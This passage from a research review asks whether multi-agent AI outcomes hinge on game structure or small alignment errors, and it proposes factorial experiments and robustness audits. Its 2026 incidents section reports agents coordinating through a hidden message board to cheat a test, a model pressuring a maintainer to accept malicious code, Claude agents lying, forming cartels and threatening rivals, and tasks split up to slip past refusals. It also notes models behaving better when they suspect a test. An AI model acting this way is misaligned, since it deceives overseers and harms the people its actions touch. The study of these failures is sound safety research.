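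Suppose instead that a change turns a tit for tat agent into one that always cooperates. Two copies cooperate throughout either way, so the change has no effect between them. Cooperation rises from 10 to 100 per cent against the program that always defects, and from 55 to 100 per cent against the random program. The agent's behaviour against the other two programs stays the same. The average effect across the four programs is about 34 points, so A is −0.34. GPT-5.2's result with the table looks similar. The table moved its cooperation by an average of 59 points against the fixed programs but by only 1 point between copies.

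Part of A may come from the design of the comparison. Of the programs, only tit for tat reacts to what the model does, so A mostly compares a partner that responds with partners that don't. Also, both players have the altered persona when copies meet, but only one has it when the model plays a program, so some of the apparent amplification could be the effect of altering two agents instead of one.

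### Changing the agents and the structure

Ye and colleagues came closer to comparing the effects of agents and structure, using a simulated social network. The network had 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion on the regulation of AI. Over 15 rounds, active agents saw their neighbours' recent posts and could write a post, share one, reply or do nothing. The study measured assortativity, which is how far agents favoured others with the same opinion when they shared and replied. It is 0 if they do so no more than chance and 1 if they interact only with agents of the same opinion.

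The persona again changed only in presentation, from a bulleted list to prose. The other changes below are structural, because they alter how often agents can act and what they can see or remember. An asterisk marks an effect that is not statistically significant.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in prose instead of a list | −0.194 | −0.002* | −0.035 | −0.023* |
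| 50% chance of being active instead of 30% | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory of four rounds instead of two | −0.009* | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed of ten posts instead of five | +0.001* | +0.010* | +0.015 | +0.008* |

For GPT-5.2, the layout of the persona had nearly three times as much effect as the chance of being active. For the other three models, activity had the largest effect and the persona had little or none. The ranking of the two factors therefore depends on which model is tested. It also depends on the size of each change, as it did with fines and error rates in the two-agent game, and there is no common scale for judging whether a new layout is a bigger change than doubling the length of a feed.

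The pattern of interaction also depended on two starting conditions, how like-minded neighbours were and which opinion group held the best-connected positions. But Ye and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so their results don't show how the effect of the persona depends on the network.

Checking only the types of action agents chose could have missed the effect on GPT-5.2. Its agents chose the same type of action in 99.7 per cent of matched decisions, whichever version of the persona they had, but they chose the same person to share or reply to in only 55.1 per cent. The real difference is smaller than this suggests, because decisions without a target were counted as disagreements. Still, the agents with prose personas interacted more often with people who held other opinions.

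Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested combinations of structure and model. They compared a single agent with an organisation of agents running on the same model, each with its own role. In ten tasks, the agents in a consultancy exchanged emails and wrote a business proposal. In two others, a software team built a system to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, the client's goal conflicted with other people's interests. The consulting tasks came from real cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies.

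Every result had a business score for how well it served the client and a separate ethics score. In the consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how well the proposal followed principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the software tasks, it depended on how much misinformation the system recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed. An organisation could therefore become more faithful to the client while becoming less faithful to the developer.

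In a summary of their work, Shen and colleagues describe a case with Claude Opus 4.1 in which the client was a bank that earned most from poorer borrowers who kept extending their loans. The single agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The organisation planned to find customers in low-income areas and offer them automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35.

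Refusals explain only about 22 per cent of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and organisations in the consulting tasks. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. The gap also doesn't depend entirely on the language model that graded the proposals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing where they came from gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and organisations 0.38.

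Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the organisations did worse. Dividing up the work had separated the agents that noticed a problem from those that could have fixed it. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. In the news task, an agent that had designed a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

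The researchers then repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how changing either the structure or the model affected the ethics score.

| Task | One agent to organisation, Opus 4.1 | One agent to organisation, Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.1 to 4.5, one agent | Opus 4.1 to 4.5, organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 | +0.504 |
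| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 | +0.213 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 | +0.171 |

In the consulting tasks, structure matters more when the comparison starts from a single Opus 4.1 agent, and the model matters more when it starts from an organisation of Opus 4.5 agents. Replacing the single Opus 4.1 agent with an organisation lowers the score by 0.48, while switching it to the newer model raises the score by only 0.07. For the Opus 4.5 organisation, going back to the older model lowers the score by 0.50, while going back to a single agent raises it by only 0.05. The sepsis task shows a smaller interaction of the same kind. The news task shows none, as the newer model improves both arrangements equally and the gap between them stays the same.

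Opus 4.5 differs from Opus 4.1 in more than alignment, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of alignment. The gap between single agents and organisations is also not universal, since Shen and colleagues found no clear overall gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send its emails in the right format.

A simulated race to build artificial general intelligence changed even more factors at once. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models each played their own developer, and the designers varied events such as tariffs or a partial nationalisation of computing power. The players' strategies seemed to shift with these events, and more communication seemed to bring more cooperation. The evidence is weak because it comes from dozens of runs of only three turns each, without statistical tests. The designers' scoring weights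 also strongly affected play. Players bought more computing power when resources counted for more, and communicated more honestly when the judges' alignment ratings did.

### The share of well-behaved agents

Shen and colleagues also varied both the agents' instructions and the design of the organisation. They sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different mixes of roles and with structures that were hierarchical, flat, centred on a hub or randomly connected. The share of agents in each consultancy whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics ranged from 0% to 100%.

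These prompts affected the scores more than the organisation's design did. As the share of agents given them rose, the ethics score fell and the business score rose. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both scores, and the design otherwise had little effect. However, the sample contained no single agents, so it left out the structural change that had mattered most with Opus 4.1. An instruction to ignore ethics is also a drastic deviation. The more informative result for small errors is that adding even a few such agents lowered the ethics score without a proportionate gain for the client.

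In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) varied the share of agents given an extra instruction to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment, and Fukui claims that alignment can have a similar effect. Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each, ten agents lived in a residential facility and came under increasingly coercive pressure, some of it sexual, over 15 turns.

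The share of agents with this instruction represents alignment with everyone affected, but it is also an initial condition, like the share of stubborn agents in the conformity studies. The language is harder to classify because it leaves the rules and the instruction unchanged but may change how a model carries out the instruction.

Fukui combined three counts into an index of "collective pathology". The index rises when agents write more private thoughts or more sexual content, and falls when they make more protective statements. The table shows the average index in the first study, which had 15 runs for each combination.

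| Agents with the instruction | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | 1.00 |

As more agents were given the instruction, the index fell (improved) in English but rose in Japanese. Fukui calls the rise in Japanese "alignment backfire". In both languages, the effect was roughly proportional to the share of agents with the instruction, with no sign of the tipping points found in the conformity studies. The scores are standardised, so they show changes within a language but can't be used to determine which language had the worse groups.

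It is doubtful that the Japanese groups behaved worse. When the scenario required forced intimacy, agents in groups where everyone had the instruction refused 74 per cent of the time in Japanese and 37 per cent in English. When it required silence, the instruction raised refusals in Japanese from 52 to 74 per cent. Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals were less useful because they appealed to group harmony instead of confronting anyone. About 89 per cent of protective statements in Japanese did this, compared with 41 per cent in English. But the Japanese figure was the same when no agent had the instruction, so the instruction didn't cause it.

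The index may have risen largely because agents wrote more private thoughts. In the 16-language study, the change in the number of private thoughts was enough to explain why the index rose in some languages and fell in others. The amounts of sexual and protective content didn't differ significantly between the two groups. An agent that writes more private thoughts may be withdrawing from the group, as Fukui believes, or may just be thinking about a disturbing situation.

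The larger study also gives less support to a general reversal. The index fell in eight languages and rose or barely changed in the other eight, with the biggest rises in Dutch, Italian and French. Across the eight languages where the instruction hadn't helped, its average effect was not distinguishable from zero. The instruction was always in English, so the results may partly reflect how well models apply English instructions to conversations in other languages.

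The Japanese result also depends on the model. Fukui's final study used 80 runs to compare Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. The improvement in English appeared with all three models, but the reversal in Japanese did not. Fukui had not predicted the reversal, which emerged from an exploratory study without a preregistered hypothesis. The finding is a good reason to test groups of agents in more than one language, but it doesn't establish that alignment generally backfires in Japanese.

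### The 2026 incidents

Outside these experiments, the evidence comes from incidents in which several factors changed together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) reviews three of them for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers had Claude break an espionage operation into harmless-looking tasks, which other Claude agents carried out.

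Like Großmann, Anderson concludes that a group may lack the safety properties of its members. In the clearest example, the espionage campaign, agents carried out parts of an operation that they might have refused as a whole. The division of labour in Shen and colleagues' organisations had a similar effect, though nobody intended it. Monitoring each agent separately can fail for the same reason.

Anderson also warns that copies of a model can go wrong together, even if none has a lasting hidden goal, because something in a shared environment might trigger bad behavior in all of them or a bad idea might spread among them. He therefore recommends monitors from a different family of models. More speculatively, he expects groups of rogue agents to develop more ambitious goals than single agents, because an agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others. The Hugging Face attack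 gives mixed support for this. Agents looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, but the group kept to a modest goal, getting the answers to its test.

His remaining lesson is that training against one kind of failure can encourage another. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic blamed this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for Opus 4.8. This is the closest the review comes to a controlled comparison. It suggests that the agents' training caused the behaviour, although the competition gave them the opportunity and the incentive.

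The cause of the Hugging Face attack is much harder to identify. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. When Anderson wrote, outsiders didn't know how much alignment training those models had received. The message board gave agents both encouragement and working exploits, but an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Contact with the group may therefore have made the agents behave worse, or the board may have brought together agents that were already misbehaving.

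OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again, which suggests that the attack didn't depend on a single unlucky start. The agents' dispositions, the impossible task they faced or the weak barriers between them could explain this. Because all three were the same both times, the repeat doesn't show which of them mattered.

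## How to test which factor matters most

None of the experiments described so far tests every combination of fidelity, structure and starting state. A full factorial experiment could do this, using a few levels of each factor. Researchers should fix the outcome and the scales before running it, because choosing them after seeing the results can determine which factor appears to matter most.

### Choosing the outcome and the levels

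Researchers should use the principals' welfare as the main outcome. Cooperation is easier to count, but in Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, communication raised contributions and lowered payoffs. Researchers should also record each principal's payoff, since the average can rise while Ana loses. They should record the worst runs as well as the mean. They can then use the same data to test all three readings of "matters more".

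To measure fidelity, the researchers first have to say whom the agent should serve. They can then test the agent on its own by having it choose between fixed payoffs for its principal and for somebody else. Its choices show how much weight it gives the other's payoff. For example, an agent that prefers 3 for each to 5 for its principal and 0 for the other must give the other's payoff more than 2/3 of the weight it gives its principal's, and further choices narrow the estimate.

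Researchers can create several levels of alignment error by training copies of one model differently or giving them different instructions. These copies have more in common than two companies' models do, so a difference in outcome is easier to trace to the change. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) used a version of this method with 625 agents on a grid. Cooperation developed in systematically different ways among variants of a model with something removed than it did with the original.

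Training an agent may affect it differently from giving it instructions. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) simulated social networks in which some agents had been trained on social media posts and others had only a written personality. With the same underlying model, the trained agents changed their opinions nearly four times as often. The training taught a style of behaviour rather than an objective, but the difference is a reason to test both training and instructions.

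Testing agents alone measures their fidelity, but it may not predict how they will act as a group. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked six older models moral questions, first alone and then in groups. The isolated agents got the same prompt as the grouped ones, including the claim that they belonged to a group, so only the interaction differed. For most models, the answers given alone did not reliably predict the group's answers, which were sometimes more extreme.

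Misalignment in a population with mixed goals needs its own measure. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that two randomly chosen members have incompatible goals. If 10 agents out of 100 share a goal that conflicts with everyone else's, the score is 0.18, and if 50 do, it is 0.51. A hundred agents with the same wrong goal would score 0, so the measure captures fidelity to the principals' goals only if the population includes the principals.

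The experiment should vary each part of the game's structure separately: the payoffs, whether agents can communicate, whether defection brings a sanction, and how many rounds the agents expect. The sanction must actually be imposed, not just described in the prompt. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) distinguishes rules that only appear in a prompt from mechanical enforcement, where an outside component blocks the action. A rule in a prompt works only if the agent follows it, so its effect partly reflects the agent's fidelity.

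Researchers can set the starting state by showing agents an invented history of earlier rounds. They can also have simple programs, some of which always defect, play the first rounds and then replace them with the agents under test. Using badly aligned agents to create a hostile start would change both fidelity and the starting state.

The researchers then test every combination of the levels, and repeat the experiment with groups of, say, 2, 8, 64 and 512 agents and with several model families. Partial versions of this design already exist. *COOP²* (2026) tested 36 settings by combining two environments, three models, three communication arrangements and two team sizes, but it didn't vary fidelity or the starting state.

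Five levels of fidelity, two levels of each of the four structural factors, three starting states, four group sizes and four models make 3,840 combinations. A first stage that needs fewer runs is to sample combinations at random. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues did this with seven factors and 1,024 possible combinations, using 595 runs. Every run provides some information about every factor, so such a sample can show which factors are worth testing in every combination. It is much worse at revealing effects that appear only in a particular combination.

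### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of cooperative moves in an experiment with two levels of each factor. Fidelity here means fidelity to everyone affected.

| | Low fidelity, hostile start | Low fidelity, friendly start | High fidelity, hostile start | High fidelity, friendly start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sanctions** | 10 | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| **Sanctions** | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

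The main effect of a factor is the difference between the average results at its two levels. Cooperation averages 75 per cent with sanctions and 30 per cent without, so the main effect of structure is 45 points. The main effect is 25 points for fidelity and 20 points for the starting state.

These averages hide how much the effect of fidelity depends on the other two factors. Without sanctions, higher fidelity adds 50 points after a friendly start but only 10 after a hostile one. With sanctions, it adds 20 points after either start. Someone who studied only the games without sanctions would find that fidelity and starting state each have an average effect of 30 points, but could not measure the effect of structure, which is the largest in the full experiment.

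### Shares of variance

Sobol indices divide the variation in an outcome among the factors. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) traces them to work by Ilya Sobol in 1993 and by Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli in 1996. The usual measure of variation is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The eight results in the example have a mean of 52.5 and a variance of 843.75.

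A factor's first-order index is the share of variance that disappears, on average, once we know that factor's level. The variance is 550 among the four results without sanctions and 125 among the four with them, which averages 337.5. Knowing the game structure therefore removes 506.25 of the original 843.75, or 60 per cent.

The total index also counts the factor's interactions with others. It is the share of variance that remains, on average, when we know every factor except this one. If we know the fidelity and the starting state, sanctions still change the result by 50, 50, 60 or 20 points, depending on the combination. Two results that differ by *x* points have a variance of (x/2)², so the average remaining variance is 562.5, or 66.7 per cent of the original.

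| Factor | Main effect | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 45 points | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Fidelity | 25 points | 18.5% | 25.2% |
| Starting state | 20 points | 11.9% | 20.7% |

The first-order indices add up to 90.4 per cent, and the other 9.6 per cent comes from interactions. The total indices add up to more than 100 per cent because each interaction counts once for every factor involved. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) notes that total indices don't show which factors interact, so a report should include the table of results too. The interaction share can also look deceptively small. Here it is under 10 per cent, even though the effect of fidelity ranges from 10 to 50 points depending on the other factors.

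This division is unique only if the factors are independent. A full factorial experiment makes them independent by running every combination of factor levels equally often, which avoids the problem Grömping described for non-experimental data.

The shares still depend on the levels that the researchers choose. Suppose they test a weaker sanction, which moves every result only half as far from its value without sanctions. The bottom row of the first table becomes 35, 45, 50 and 80. Structure's first-order index falls from 60 to 23 per cent, while fidelity's rises to 35 per cent and becomes the largest, even though the agents and the way they respond to sanctions have not changed.

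The same thing happens with real data. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the choice of model explained 10.2 per cent of the variance when groups combined two models and 31.7 per cent when they combined four. The share explained by the agents' personas fell from 8.6 to 5.6 per cent.

Real experiments also contain chance variation between runs, which the example leaves out. The choice of model was the most important factor in simulations by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, but it explained only 9 per cent of the variance in how far a network moved towards consensus.

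Experimenters can make their results depend less on the ranges they choose by using levels that occur in practice, such as the rules of existing platforms and the measured difference between two releases of a model. They can also calculate how much of one factor makes up for a given change in another. In Ana and Ben's game with a fine F for defection, mutual cooperation requires a weight above (2 − F)/3 on the other's payoff. If both agents' weights fall by 0.03, raising the fine by 0.09 offsets the fall. This ratio doesn't depend on how widely the experimenters varied the two factors. A principal would still need to know which change is cheaper.

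### Finding thresholds and compounding

An experiment that tests only two levels of fidelity can show that fidelity matters but not how. In Ana and Ben's original game, the average payoff rises in two sudden jumps, but an experiment with only the weights 0 and 1 couldn't distinguish them from a steady rise.

Detecting a threshold takes many small steps, and most of them should be close to the intended value, because the dispute is about small errors. Researchers can start with a coarse sweep and then test the midpoint of any interval where the outcome jumps. If the coarse steps are 0.1 apart, halving the interval four times locates the jump to within 0.01.

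Researchers should also look at individual runs. When cooperation averages 50 per cent, every group may be cooperating half the time, or some groups may always cooperate while others never do. The second pattern suggests a tipping point nearby. Repeating the sweep from both a hostile and a friendly start shows whether the threshold depends on the starting conditions, as it should if both resting states are stable.

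To measure compounding, researchers can plant a deviation of known size at the first stage of a process and compare the result with matched runs that have no planted deviation. If k, the factor by which each stage multiplies the deviation it inherits, is constant, the errors that each stage adds are the same on average in both sets of runs, so they cancel out of the difference. After t stages, then,

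k = (final difference / planted difference)^(1/t)

Suppose the planted deviation is 0.05. If the difference after ten stages is 0.13, k is about 1.10 and the deviation is growing. If it is 0.017, k is about 0.90 and the deviation is shrinking.

Planting deviations of several sizes would test Christiano's idea of a basin, in which k is below 1 for small deviations but not for large ones. Running the same chains with and without a human check at every tenth stage would show how much k depends on structure. The measurement has to stop before the deviation nears its maximum, because a deviation that large has little room left to grow and k would look too small.

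### How many runs

Suppose each run either ends in cooperation or doesn't, and the researchers want to compare two conditions in which the true rates are 45 and 55 per cent. The usual standard is a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, called 80 per cent power. The number of runs for each condition is then about

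n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives about 390. Halving the difference to 5 points roughly quadruples the number, so small effects are expensive to study. With 30 runs per condition, a yes-or-no outcome near 50 per cent has to differ by about 34 points to be detected with the same power.

A factorial experiment makes better use of its runs. In the invented example, each main effect compares four conditions with the other four, so about 98 runs in each of the eight conditions are enough to detect a main effect of 10 points. Testing whether factors interact takes the most runs. Detecting that one factor's effect is 10 points larger at one level of a second factor than at the other takes four times as many runs as detecting the main effect, or about 390 per condition. At that rate, the 3,840 combinations above would need nearly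 1.5 million runs, so a first stage that uses far fewer is useful.

An outcome measured on a continuous scale can need fewer runs if it varies little. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found that estimates of how models behave in simple games improved little after 10 to 20 simulations. That number is enough to describe a model's typical behaviour, but not to detect a slight change in it. With five repeats per setting, as in *COOP²*, a difference between two settings must be about two standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

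Each of these figures counts independent runs. Agents in the same run influence one another, so with a correlation of 0.25 between them, 64 agents provide only about as much information as four independent ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each whole game as one unit, which gives 10,000 units rather than 200,000 separate decisions.

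### When an instruction doesn't set the intended value

The easiest way to vary fidelity is to tell some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish. Han and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. They had five models each play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, in five languages. They told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and tested every pairing of these instructions. They also multiplied all the payoffs by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when told to be cooperative than when told to be selfish.

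| Model | No payoff above 1 | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish, whatever the size of the payoffs. All five models did so when the payoffs were smallest. Han and colleagues don't claim to know why. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so a model may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police. That wouldn't explain why the effect changed direction with the payoffs for Claude and Gemini. An experimenter who labelled the "selfish" agents as low in fidelity without checking how they behaved could get the sign of the effect wrong.

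Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, so in theory it should not affect cooperation. But Grok's cooperation ranged from 27 to 91 per cent across the ten payoff scales. Claude's changed least, ranging from 37 to 45 per cent. A test of game structure should include a change like this as a placebo. If multiplying the payoffs by ten moves cooperation as much as adding a sanction does, the effect of the sanction may come from the new numbers in the prompt rather than the new incentives.

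Averaging over models would have hidden much of this variation. The average across all five changed by only 15 points, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so. Researchers should therefore report each model's results separately before combining them.

Some wording changes affect results much more than others. Changing "Now make your decision" to "Please make your decision now" made no credible difference in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, but turning a persona from sentences into a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats differences in wording as random variation to average over, and recommends reporting the effects of the model and its settings separately. If equivalent wordings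 typically shift a result by 10 points, a condition tested with only one wording can be off by that much, no matter how many times it is run. Averaging over ten wordings reduces the typical error to about 3 points.

A model may also recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma, or suspect that it is being tested, and behave differently from how it would for a customer. If it appears faithful only in tests, the experiment will overestimate fidelity and underestimate the damage from errors. Researchers can present the same payoffs as an ordinary task, such as sharing an online service, and compare the results with those from the textbook version. They can also check the agents' reasoning for signs that they suspect a test, although finding none proves little.

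### Robustness audits

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the claims researchers draw from a simulation should be no stronger than their checks on it. A study that only suggests a hypothesis should at least show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one random seed or one model. A causal claim requires more checks, and a claim meant to guide policy requires the most. "Structure matters more than alignment" is a causal claim, and people already use claims like it to argue for policies.

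TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) lists kinds of changes to test. Eight change the simulated system, such as its model, the agents' goals, their memory, the rules of interaction, the network or the size of the population. Another five change only how the prompt presents the same system: its format, the order of instructions, the wording, how it shows past events, and the sequence of interactions.

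An accompanying audit card sets out five steps. Researchers state the claim, decide which changes are relevant to it, and record in advance what they will vary and what result would preserve the claim. They then report how sensitive the result was, and limit the claim to match. A claim is "robust" if it holds under every change in an adequate audit, and "scope-limited" if it holds under only some of the relevant conditions. It is "implementation-sensitive" if a change that shouldn't matter overturns it, and "inconclusive" if the audit was too narrow or imprecise.

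Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own experiments with GPT-5.2. They rated the claim that their agents cooperated stably as implementation-sensitive, because the result depended on the layout of the persona. They rated the claim that their social network produced echo chambers as inconclusive, because they couldn't tell from changes in the pattern's strength whether it had crossed any stated threshold for an echo chamber.

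For the invented experiment, the claim could be that the main effect of sanctions is at least 10 points larger than that of fidelity. The gap in that experiment is 20 points. The claim would be implementation-sensitive if the gap disappeared when the persona was rewritten as a bulleted list, and scope-limited if the gap held only in groups of more than 16 agents.

The card needs some adjustment for experiments on AI agents because it was designed for simulations of people, where the layout of a prompt has no human counterpart. Companies write their agents' instructions as lists or as prose, so sensitivity to layout may be a real property of deployed systems and a cause of unintended behaviour. If so, the experiment should include layout as a factor.

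In response to the objection that such audits cost too much, the May paper recommends that researchers first vary whatever the claimed mechanism depends on, use a meaningful range of alternatives, and test several model families before generalising about AI agents. Some critics also say that every method is sensitive to something, and the paper replies that other fields have developed standard checks for that reason.

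The group's own results support the call for checks. In the May paper, doubling the number of posts that GPT-5.2 agents saw strengthened their tendency to interact with like-minded agents by a statistically significant 0.030, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the October paper, the same model showed the opposite pattern, with an effect of 0.001 for the number of posts and a significant 0.068 for activity. Both papers used 30 runs per condition. Their statistical tests differed, but that can't explain why the effect of the number of posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

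### What tabletop exercises can add

Some questions involve governments and companies that nobody can put in a factorial experiment. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, people act as states and technology companies racing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

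They recalled that races usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which was hard to achieve and usually came from government intervention. This seems to support the view that game structure determines the outcome, since different players kept producing similar stories.

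The evidence is weak, though, because the game was built to resemble a race and to make players aware of catastrophic risks. Similar stories may therefore reflect the game's rules rather than how the real world works. The facilitators' memories are also not a controlled comparison. Even if the organisers had randomly divided the 43 games between two sets of rules, they could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 40 percentage points in how often the games ended in cooperation. Human players also can't show what a slightly misaligned AI system would do.

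Such games are more useful for deciding what an experiment should include. Players often stole AI models or algorithmic secrets, formed blocs along national lines, and deceived one another about agreements to slow down. American elections disrupted long-term plans. A payoff table written in advance would probably omit several of these, and each could be included as a structural factor in a later test with AI agents.

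### Results that would favour each position

Sourbut and colleagues built some games in which structure causes the loss and others in which small mistakes do, so no single game can show which cause is typical. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a sample of tasks that resemble real deployments and report how often each cause appears.

If structure and starting state decide the outcome, small changes in fidelity should barely affect welfare in most of these tasks, while realistic changes in rules or starting states should affect it a lot. Swapping one competent model for another should make little difference. In simulations with competition, populations that begin with different agents should end up behaving alike. Estimates of k should stay below 1 under ordinary rules and exceed 1, if at all, only when the rules remove opportunities for correction.

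If small errors matter most, then in most tasks a deviation of a few hundredths on the fidelity scale should change welfare more than realistic changes to the rules or starting state. Planted deviations should keep growing despite ordinary checks. The effect should persist under new wordings and be larger than that of a placebo change. An effect that appears only between the "selfish" and "cooperative" extremes wouldn't count, because that difference isn't small.

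If the third view is right, the effect of the same small deviation will differ widely, or even change sign, between structures or starting states. In the invented example, fidelity adds 10 to 50 points depending on the combination, which fits this view even though structure has the largest main effect. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could predict the variation, for instance by calculating from the payoffs where a threshold should lie and then finding it there. If the effect of fidelity were about the same in every combination, the third view would be wrong, and a single ranking of the factors would make sense for the ranges tested.
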